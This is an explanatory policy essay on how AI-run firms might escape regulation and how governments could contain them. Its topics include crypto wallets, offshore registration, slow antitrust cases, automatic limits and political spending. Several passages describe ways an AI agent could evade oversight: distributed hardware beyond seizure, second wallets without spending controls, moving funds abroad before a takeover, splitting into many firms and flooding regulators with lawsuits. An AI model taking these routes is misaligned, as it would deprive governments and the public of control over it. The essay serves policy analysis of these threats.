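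An agent also has to run on a computer. A court can order a cloud company to close the agent's account, or a developer to cut off its access to a model. If investigators seize the machine, they may find the private key. In 2021 the FBI used a private key to recover about $2.3 million of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to hackers.

To avoid this, an agent could run an openly available model on a network of computers with many owners. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between the developers ElizaOS and Oasis that offers something similar, using sealed areas of computer chips to keep the agent's workings secret. Officials would then have to find many owners, perhaps in several countries. The agent would lose access to models that developers keep private, and probably some speed.

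Human trading partners are the hardest thing for an AI agent to do without. A shop needs a landlord, suppliers and customers, and a court can give orders to all of them. The police can also seize the goods in a warehouse without anyone's private key.

Marino and Juels would build some controls into the wallet, such as a spending limit or a rule that a human must also sign each payment. These controls would help an owner who wanted to restrain an agent, but would do little if the agent could open a second wallet that lacked them.

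### What is left for an agent that avoids them all?

Such an agent could still trade coins, lend them, run smart contracts and buy services from people who accept cryptocurrency without checking who is buying. But it would pay higher prices, which would slow its growth. Suppose a shop with $5 million of assets buys goods for $9 million a year and sells them for $10 million, a return of 20%. If suppliers willing to deal with an anonymous buyer charged 5% more, the goods would cost an extra $450,000 and the return would fall to 11%. At that rate, the agent in the worked example would need 54 years instead of 28 to reach half of all wealth.

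There seems to be no reliable figure for how much money AI agents hold or spend in cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels point out that a blockchain does not show whether a person or an agent sent a payment. But the total value of all cryptocurrency, about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, puts a rough ceiling on what they hold. Some $300 billion of that was stablecoins, most of which their issuers could freeze. The remaining $2.7 trillion was about 0.6% of the world's household wealth, which UBS put at $454 trillion for the end of 2022. An agent that owned all of that $2.7 trillion would have less than the 1% that the agent in the worked example starts with.

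The $2.7 trillion ceiling would rise if coins became more valuable, and an agent can do serious harm with far less. But an agent that wanted a large share of the world's wealth would eventually have to buy land, factories or shares, and governments can seize those from their legal owners. The agent could pay a person to hold them on its behalf, but that person could keep everything, and the agent could not sue to get it back.

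## Could an AI-run firm escape the rules by moving abroad?

A government can seize land and factories in its own territory, but it has less control over the company that owns them if that company is registered in another country. An AI-run firm could therefore try regulatory arbitrage, choosing a legal form or country because its rules are weaker. It might register abroad to avoid a capital requirement, or a rule that a human must control every company, and keep selling to the same customers.

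### Why the place of registration matters

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the place where a company registers usually sets its internal rules, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* shows that the doctrine covers much more than relations among shareholders, directors and managers. The place of registration also determines whether a human must help to control the company and what it must disclose about its owners. Normally only that place can dissolve the company, so other governments cannot threaten to withdraw its charter.

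The Danish owners of a company called Centros used this doctrine in the 1990s to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. They registered Centros in Britain, which had no minimum for private companies, did no business there, and applied to open a branch in Denmark. Danish officials refused, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that they had to register the branch. If a $5.6 million minimum covered only companies registered at home, the delivery firm that needed that much at stake before it would buy a safety system could avoid the minimum in the same way.

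### What an AI-run firm can and cannot move

Changing a company's registration is easy for human-run firms too. Without moving any machines, a company can sell its assets to a new foreign company, merge with one or, in some places, convert itself by filing a form. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies move both in and out by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed neither. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register there while keeping its registration at home, so the company can leave quickly if its home government turns against it.

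AI-run firms have a larger advantage in moving their management. A human-run firm has to persuade its managers to move their families, whereas an AI agent can start work on a foreign server within minutes. This weakens any rule that depends on where a firm's managers are, as some tax and company laws do. If an agent runs on servers in Iceland one day and Singapore the next, officials will struggle to say where it manages the firm.

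Customers, shops and farmland stay where they are when a firm moves abroad. Data centres are also hard to move because they need land, chips and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States. A firm that left could still rent American computing power or an American model, but the US government could then cut off access, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

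Some governments also make leaving expensive. EU countries tax a company's unrealised gains when it moves its tax residence abroad. American tax law still treats a company as American after it moves its registration abroad if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new company. Neither rule affects a firm that registers abroad from the start.

### Would strict rules drive AI-run firms offshore?

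Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is trying to attract these firms, telling them "We are open for business" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*). He offers a low corporate tax and promises to leave AI unregulated. According to PYMNTS, shareholders could also choose which country's corporate governance law applies to their company, so they could use another country's rules without moving there. The Next Web describes a separate package of incentives to attract large data centres, the part of the business that is hardest to move.

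In September 2026 Milei repeated the offer of limited liability at the United Nations, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). Experts interviewed by the news agency EFE described the plan, which was still a bill, as a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

Milei does not expect the plan to produce giant firms. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), an official reply to Yuval Noah Harari, he argues that firms should become smaller because AI makes it cheaper to start a business. Individual firms may become smaller, but in Ely and Szentes's model the machines take over an economy made up entirely of tiny firms, and one owner or one agent can control many companies.

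Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that a ban would push AI-run business offshore. Their warning is more convincing for an online casino or a cryptocurrency trader, which could leave and keep many of its customers, than for a grocer. A grocer registered in the Marshall Islands would still need American warehouses, drivers and banks to sell food in Delaware.

LoPucki expects competition for registration fees to end with no meaningful regulation, because companies that can choose their regulator will choose the least demanding one. The law professor Roberta Romano disagrees, calling this competition the "genius of American corporate law". She argues that states have to offer rules that investors like, since investors will pay less for shares in a badly governed company. This protects people who can refuse to invest, but not people outside the company, who would suffer if an AI-run firm came to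 own most of an economy, even as its investors welcomed the result.

### Do governments really weaken their rules to compete?

The clearest evidence comes from Europe after the Centros ruling. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner found that people from other EU countries set up more than 67,000 private companies in Britain between 2003 and 2006, largely to avoid minimum capital and other costs of registering at home. Other governments then lowered their requirements. France cut its minimum from €7,500 to €1 in 2003, Germany introduced a type of company with a €1 minimum in 2008, and the Netherlands abolished its €18,000 minimum in 2012. Later research found that more people started companies after such reforms, but the reforms also removed a rule that lawmakers might want for AI-run firms.

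The American evidence is more mixed. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that most states barely compete with Delaware, because they would earn little from winning. Delaware does respond when it risks losing large companies. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and in March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners.

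Governments have also competed on tax. The average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano found that a country typically cut its rate by about 0.7 percentage points when other countries cut theirs by one point. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. The companies shifted these profits mostly on paper and left their factories where they were.

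Banks also look for weaker rules. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in 2012 that banks sent more money to countries with lighter regulation. This doesn't show that governments weaken their rules to attract banks, and after the 2008 crisis most governments made bank rules stricter. The race to weaken rules seems fastest where a firm can benefit from another country's rules by moving only its paperwork. An AI-run firm can move its management almost as easily as its paperwork, so it might speed up the race.

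### How a country can reach a foreign firm

Judge Hand's 1945 ruling against Alcoa also established the effects doctrine, under which a country applies its antitrust law to conduct abroad that affects its own market. Several foreign aluminium companies had agreed in Switzerland to limit their output. Hand held that American law covered the agreement if the companies intended it to affect imports into the United States and it actually affected them. Congress later required the effect to be direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar test in 2017. Europe's merger rules also apply to foreign firms. In 2001 the European Commission stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both companies were American and American officials had agreed to let the deal proceed.

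The effects doctrine extends a country's existing law to foreign firms, but it does not fill gaps in that law. If a domestic AI-run firm can legally grow by charging less, so can a foreign one. A judgment is also hard to collect from a firm with no local assets.

Governments can instead attach conditions to doing business in their market. American states usually require foreign companies to do little more than register, pay a fee and name a local agent who can receive lawsuits. Financial rules are much tougher. Since 2016 the United States has required a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in American subsidiaries to place them under an American holding company with its own capital. A 2010 tax law makes foreign banks report their American customers' accounts or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, and more than 100 governments have made agreements to help their banks comply.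 A country with a size cap could similarly require each large foreign AI-run firm to put its local business into a local company, whose assets officials could count.

A country can also refuse to recognise a foreign company. Under the "real seat" doctrine, which several European countries apply, a company must register in the country where its head office is. If it doesn't, courts may treat it as if it had never become a company, and its owners can lose their limited liability. EU law stops Germany from doing this to companies from other EU countries. But in 2021, after Britain had left the EU, a Munich court ruled that a British company managed from Germany no longer counted as a company there.

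Refusal would seriously threaten an AI-run firm without owners. If a human-run business loses its company, people can still own its property and sign its contracts, but an AI agent cannot legally do either. The agent could try to avoid the doctrine by running on servers elsewhere, so lawmakers would do better to base the test on where the firm's customers and assets are. Hoel and Aguirre would apply their human-controller rule to foreign companies too, but Markovic says they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed elsewhere.

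### Three attempts at common rules

If every country had the same rules, firms would gain nothing by moving. Governments have tried to agree on common rules for bank capital, money laundering and corporate tax.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed in 1988 that international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Japan and other countries had hesitated until 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard and suggested that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. The committee's rules have no legal force until members write them into their own laws. In 2014 the committee rated the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty. Large banks' core capital still rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. Members have been slower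 to adopt the last set of reforms. Britain postponed most of its version to January 2027, and the United States had no final rule by the end of 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) enforces its money-laundering standards by naming countries that fall short. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses by a deadline. In June 2026, the grey list had 22 countries and a harsher list had North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). Banks are wary of customers from listed countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the foreign money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Countries therefore work to get off the list. The FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa after they completed their plans (FATF, 2025),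 and it also removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026).

The FATF could add a rule that every company must name a human who controls it, and then list countries that register companies without one. But it decides by consensus, and Argentina is a member. It has also been gentler with powerful countries. It has never put the United States on its grey list, although it criticised the country in 2016 for doing too little to prevent the misuse of companies, and LoPucki cites research in which American firms that set up companies had the world's worst record of checking customers' identities.

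The 15% minimum corporate tax lets other countries collect what a tax haven does not. It applies to groups with annual revenue above €750 million (Shaw, *What the OECD Side-by-Side Deal Means for US Multinationals*). If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profit at 5%, it owes another €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates can. A haven therefore gains little by charging less than 15%. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025.

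The United States never adopted these rules and objected to other countries taxing its companies under them. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiations agreed to let the minimum tax operate alongside the American system. Groups with an American parent can now avoid the second and third of these taxes, but not the domestic top-up taxes. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* reports that the United States is the only country whose system qualifies for this treatment. The domestic taxes were still in force in August, according to RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026). In June Japan was the only G7 member that had written the deal into law, according to a letter from the business group ACT (2026).

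In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges consider the deal flawed but better than abandoning the tax. Under the deal, an AI-run firm with an American parent could escape the top-up tax by reporting its profits in a country that doesn't have one. The United States has its own tax on foreign profits, but a company can offset low tax in one country against high tax in another.

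Even without exceptions, a 15% tax on profit would cut the growth of the agent in the worked example only from 20% to 17% a year, and the agent would own half of all wealth after 33 years instead of 28. A firm can also postpone tax by deducting the cost of equipment early, and the rules treat most of that postponed tax as already paid. An agent that kept buying robots could therefore postpone much of the 15% tax.

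### Which limits need other countries to agree?

The government of a large market can act alone when a limit depends on what a firm does or owns there. It can require IDs for agents that sell to its residents, insurance for local shops, and approval for mergers that affect customers there. Firms sometimes follow a large market's strict standard everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Many car makers did this with California's emissions rules. AI-run firms have less reason to do so because they can run a different version of an agent in each country at little cost.

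Limiting a firm's worldwide wealth requires more countries to take part. Suppose some countries cap the agent at 5% of the wealth within their borders, wherever its companies are registered, and it keeps growing as before everywhere else. In the table, each country's share of the world's wealth is assumed to stay the same.

| Share of world wealth in countries with the cap | Most the agent could ever own | Years to half of all wealth |
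|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 28 |
| 30% | 72% | 33 |
| 50% | 53% | 46 |
| 66% | 37% | Never |
| 95% | 10% | Never |

The United States has roughly 30% of the world's household wealth. Acting alone, it could keep the agent small at home but would delay its growth worldwide by only about five years. The United States, China and the EU have about two-thirds of that wealth, so together they could stop the agent from ever owning half. Limiting it to a tenth would require nearly every country to act.

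Each country with a cap would also need to know who owns or controls the foreign companies that hold assets there, and it can demand this information without a treaty. Since 2022 Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to register their beneficial owners, and those that refuse generally cannot sell the land.

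## Can regulators act before an AI-run firm outgrows them?

Officials may need years to stop an AI-run firm that is breaking the law, even if they know who owns it. The table shows how long four cases against technology companies took, how much the defendant's yearly revenue grew between the year the case began and the year it ended, and how much a firm would have grown over the same period at three steady rates.

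| Case | Years | Defendant's revenue | At 20% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Microsoft, May 1998 to November 2002 | 4.5 | 2.1 times | 2.3 times | 23 times | 510 times |
| United States v. Google (search), October 2020 to September 2025 | 4.9 | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 30 times | 890 times |
| FTC v. Meta, December 2020 to November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.3 times | 2.4 times | 30 times | 890 times |
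| European Commission, Google Shopping, November 2010 to June 2017 | 6.6 | 3.8 times | 3.3 times | 97 times | 9,400 times |

Over a round five years, the three rates make a firm 2.5, 32 and about 1,000 times as large.

The real delays are longer than the table shows. The American figures leave out the investigations before the lawsuits, and the FTC's five years against Meta produced no remedy. Google had to change its European search results in 2017, but its appeals lasted until September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began.

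In the US search case against Google, the trial began almost three years after the complaint. The judge took another 11 months to rule against the company and 13 more to decide on a remedy. The Justice Department had sought sweeping penalties, according to CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today*. In July 2026 enforcers were still asking an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google has told the trial court that officials want measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

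Such delays matter less for the agent in the worked example, which grows 20% a year. If officials sued when it held 5% of all wealth and won five years later, it would hold about 10% by then. A firm that doubled every six months could grow from $10 million to $10 billion in the same five years.

### How fast do real companies grow?

The best evidence on very fast growth comes from the companies that develop AI. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). A firm that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

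Growth has since slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales up a recent period to a full year, so one good month can inflate it. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion.

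Anthropic put its annualized revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and that figure grew roughly 80-fold in 22 months. A firm that starts small can clearly double its revenue every six months, but this becomes much less plausible as the firm grows. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every six months for another five years, it would reach about $70 trillion a year, more than half of current world output.

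People run both companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's founders to largely control it indefinitely through a special class of share. The figures therefore show how fast demand for AI can make a company grow, but they don't measure how fast one could grow under an AI manager. Most of the AI-run businesses described earlier still lose money.

Even the AI developers cannot grow without more computing power. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It must pay for some of this capacity even if unused. If new data centres open late, it may have to limit usage or delay new customers, an analyst warns in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Electricity is another constraint. Lawrence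 Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took about five years from requesting a grid connection to completion, which is as long as a large antitrust case takes.

Many of Anthropic's contracts also let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company expects its growth rate to fall. Insiders at OpenAI blame its flat revenue on customers who have not increased their spending, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

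The last constraint on growth is money. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, Forlini reports. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Landymore. An agent that used only its own profits would need a 300% annual return to double its money every six months. Any AI-run firm growing that fast would probably need outside investors, so officials could intervene when it tries to raise money. American companies already have to register a public share sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before completing it.

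### Powers that work in days

Officials have to start a slow procedure early. Suppose they want to stop a firm before it has $10 billion of assets, and a case takes five years. They must sue when the firm has $4 billion if it grows at 20% a year, $310 million if it doubles every year, and only $10 million if it doubles every six months. Few officials would notice a $10 million firm or have much reason to sue it. If the procedure took three months, they could wait until even the fastest-growing of these firms had $7 billion.

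Merger control became faster after Congress passed a law in 1976 requiring companies to report large purchases before completing them. Before that, El Paso Natural Gas bought another pipeline company in 1957 and kept it until 1974 while the case went through the courts. Companies must now report purchases above about $130 million and usually wait 30 days before completing them. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must still go to court to block a deal.

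An interim order restrains a firm while the main case continues. In October 2019 the European Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing certain exclusivity terms, less than four months after opening a formal investigation. It was the Commission's first interim order in 18 years. To issue one, the Commission must show a probable breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Showing this takes time, which discourages the Commission from using interim orders.

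Stock exchanges can halt trading within seconds. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the current rules, each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes without anyone having to prove that a trader did something wrong.

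American regulators often close a failing bank on a Friday and reopen its branches under a new owner on Monday. They must normally take over a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. Under another rule, which is closer to a size cap, a bank whose capital falls below the required minimum generally may not increase its average assets from one quarter to the next until regulators accept its plan to rebuild that capital.

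Trading halts and bank takeovers are fast because lawmakers and regulators agreed on the powers beforehand, so regulators don't have to persuade a judge first. The trigger is often a number, such as a price or a capital ratio, which takes much less time to establish than misconduct. The firm then has to get the order undone. The owners of a closed national bank, for instance, have 30 days to ask a court to remove the receiver, the official who has taken over. Existing export-control powers likewise let the Commerce Department act quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

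A regulator's power to act quickly is of little use if the wrong measure triggers it. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled from $71 billion to $211 billion in the two years to the end of 2021. Stricter rules for large banks began to apply to it late, partly because the Federal Reserve measured size as an average over four quarters. Its official capital ratio looked healthy because it left out losses on bonds the bank had not sold. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

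An AI agent could react faster than a bank's managers. If it expected officials to take over the firm on Friday evening, it could send the firm's money abroad that afternoon. Officials would have to freeze the accounts before they told the firm about the takeover order.

### Checking the rules at every transaction

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer legal questions too slowly for agents that act within seconds. They propose registering every agent and tying it to an identified person or company. Before each act takes effect, software would check it against the agent's contracts and the law in force at that moment. A "legal kill switch" could revoke an agent's authority.

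Stockbrokers already do something similar. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required them to block orders that exceed preset financial limits. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. The duty to check every order did not help much because Knight carried out the checks badly. Blycha and colleagues therefore favour an independent registry over rules that each firm writes for itself. They list agents outside the system as one limit of their design, which they have not yet tested in practice.

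Small error rates also become a serious problem at this scale. If software checks a billion legitimate payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it makes 100,000 mistakes a day. If each appeal takes a person ten minutes, correcting those mistakes requires about 2,100 full-time reviewers. Even simple triggers can misfire in large numbers. On 24 August 2015, American share-trading rules caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds whose prices traders were already struggling to work out.

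Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the burden of correcting an error falls on people who cannot bear it. From 2015 the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software spread the year's income evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so treated the benefit claims as false. The student then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people in this way.

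Regulators can close banks quickly because it is up to the bank to get the decision overturned. Australia's Robodebt scheme put the same burden on the people it accused. American courts allow the government to act before a hearing in some emergencies, provided that a prompt hearing follows. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the takeover of a savings association on this basis. Under the later test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the harm to the person, the risk of error and the government's interest. A $10 billion firm that has to stop expanding for a month loses some profit, which the government could repay, while a family that loses its income for a month may lose its home. Automatic rules are therefore easier to justify for large firms than for everyone who uses an AI agent.

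Kolt expects AI enforcers to both strengthen and undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law, and warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. If every bank used the same software to interpret the law, one mistaken interpretation could stop thousands of lawful businesses at once.

### Which limits on growth could be automatic?

Spending limits like the one in Maria's mandate are the easiest to automate. A licence can expire on a fixed date unless the firm renews it. A bank could suspend the account of a firm whose compulsory insurance had lapsed. These rules leave little room for interpretation, so most errors would come from bad data, and a person could correct them quickly.

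Lawmakers could partly automate a size cap by copying the banking rule and freezing a firm's total assets once its accounts crossed a threshold. Software cannot easily value land or a firm's own code, so the freeze would depend on how accurate and recent the accounts were. A firm that doubled in size every six months could quadruple between yearly reports, but would grow only about 12% between monthly ones. A wealth tax would also require valuing these hard-to-price assets, although banks could withhold the part that falls on cash.

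Most antitrust enforcement would remain slow. Software can compare a payment with a limit, but deciding whether a contract unlawfully excludes rivals requires studying the market and what the rivals could have done without the contract. Detecting an enterprise that has split itself into several firms would also be slow, because each firm would pass an automatic check. An aggregation rule would work faster if it presumed that firms with the same declared owner were one firm until they proved otherwise, but people would still have to investigate firms with different owners.

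A law could also limit how fast AI-run firms grow. Any such firm with more than $1 billion of assets that doubled within a year would have to stop expanding until a regulator approved further growth, though it could keep paying its staff and suppliers. This rule would also delay harmless firms with a popular product, and some firms would rush to buy assets just before they reached the trigger. China withdrew its automatic stock market halts within a week in January 2016, partly because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The agent in the worked example would never reach the trigger, because it grows at only 20% a year. Stopping it would take a limit on size, but officials would have several years to enforce one.

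## Could AI-run firms weaken their own regulators?

A firm that grows slowly enough for officials to stop it also has years to influence them. It could win over its regulator, pressure lawmakers and courts, or become so useful that the government is afraid to punish it. Human-run companies have done all of this, though no AI-run firm seems to have tried yet.

### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

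Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In the best-known explanation, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out competitors.

A rule that costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and passes the money to ten firms gives each firm $10 million. Each firm can then afford lobbyists, while no customer would spend more than $1 to fight the rule. Stigler tested this idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, and railways wanted low ones. Limits were higher in states with many farm trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

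Licensing gives a captured regulator an easy way to protect existing firms. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start a major American airline and approved none. But Congress ended these controls in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines, so an industry does not always keep a regulator that favors it.

Reason's opinion piece *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* predicts that AI rules will also protect the largest firms, since only they can afford to comply, but it has no data on AI. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president and investors have paid for a campaign against strict regulation, so not every large developer expects to benefit from strict regulation.

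If licensed AI-run firms captured their regulator and it refused new applicants, an agent already in business would have fewer rivals and might grow faster than it would without licensing. A large firm would find it harder to turn a size cap to its advantage, so it would lobby to raise or repeal the cap.

Firms in the same industry often leave lobbying to one another, because they all benefit no matter which of them pays for it. Ten firms run by copies of one agent with a shared goal would not have this problem. They would have fewer jobs to offer officials who hope to work in the industry later, but they could still hire former officials as lobbyists. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients pay for connections as well as expertise.

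### Would AI-run companies have political rights?

American companies may not give money directly to candidates for federal office, but in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court allowed them to spend as much as they like on their own political advertising. They can also fund super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

Harari warns that AI-run companies would inherit such rights. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* reports the argument that they could own assets, sue people and donate to campaigns that further their goals. A country that recognised them might become an "AI state", where non-human corporations in effect rule the people.

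Milei replied that an agent would fear bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation if it valued its survival or resources, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. These penalties deter an agent only if officials are willing to impose them, and political spending could make officials less willing.

Harari's warning applies even where the law denies personhood to AI. An American company whose owner lets an agent make every decision can already buy political advertising. It is less clear whether a company with no human owners could do the same. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court defended companies' right to political speech partly because they are "associations of citizens", which an ownerless company is not. But it also reasoned that voters benefit from hearing an argument regardless of who makes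 it.

Foreign companies may not spend on American elections. An AI-run firm registered in Argentina could do so only through an American subsidiary that used its own American earnings, and foreigners could take no part in the spending decisions. If the parent's agent made those decisions, the subsidiary would probably break the law.

### What the AI industry's money bought in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). People run the companies behind this money, but the spending is the closest available evidence of the political influence an AI-run firm could buy.

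The AI industry was divided over regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two super PAC networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

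Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who also lost.

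The cryptocurrency industry spent twice as much and did little better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races where either industry had spent money and a result was known by 4 November. The side they backed lost nine of them. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won.

Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. White argues that such groups support safe candidates to reward loyalty and look powerful, because much of their influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

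More money might not have helped. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $446 million and that only one of the candidates he backed in 21 races won. But these losses are weak evidence that the money had no effect, since donors may spend most where their candidate is in trouble.

Money may also buy attention between elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior staff were more than three times as likely to attend if the office had learned the visitors were donors. Such access could be valuable to an AI-run firm because few voters follow the rules on how officials count linked companies.

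Political spending may achieve more per dollar in the states, since they grant company charters and have led on AI regulation. AI companies, mainly Meta and Google, had put more than $20 million into state races by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). These sums are small for the industry. The $79 million that AI groups spent on Congress is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

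Competition between AI companies limited their influence because Public First spent heavily to oppose Leading the Future's position. If copies of one agent with a shared goal ran most of the large firms, such an opponent might not exist.

### Comments and lawsuits by the thousand

American agencies must consider public comments before they adopt most rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but AI agents could word every comment differently.

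Lawsuits take up more of an agency's time. Suppose an enterprise files 10,000 suits against its regulator, and each takes a government lawyer 20 hours. The suits would occupy 100 lawyers for a year. Court fees of $405 per suit would total about $4 million, far less than the $80 million a year that the enterprise in the earlier example gained by splitting.

Large numbers of small claims have already changed Amazon's behaviour. The company used to require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration, where it paid most of the fees. It dropped the requirement in 2021, after lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers.

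Courts are better protected. Judges can combine similar cases, fine people who bring baseless ones and stop repeat offenders from filing without permission. A company can also sue in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, who risks punishment for filing baseless claims. To file many claims, AI-run firms would need many human lawyers willing to sign them, and this rule would matter more as drafting became cheaper.

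### When a government cannot do without a firm

In 2002 American prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, some 28,000 Americans lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Prosecutors became more cautious. In 2012 the bank HSBC, whose failures had let drug cartels launder money, paid $1.9 billion but avoided a criminal conviction. A congressional inquiry found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared that charges would harm the financial system.

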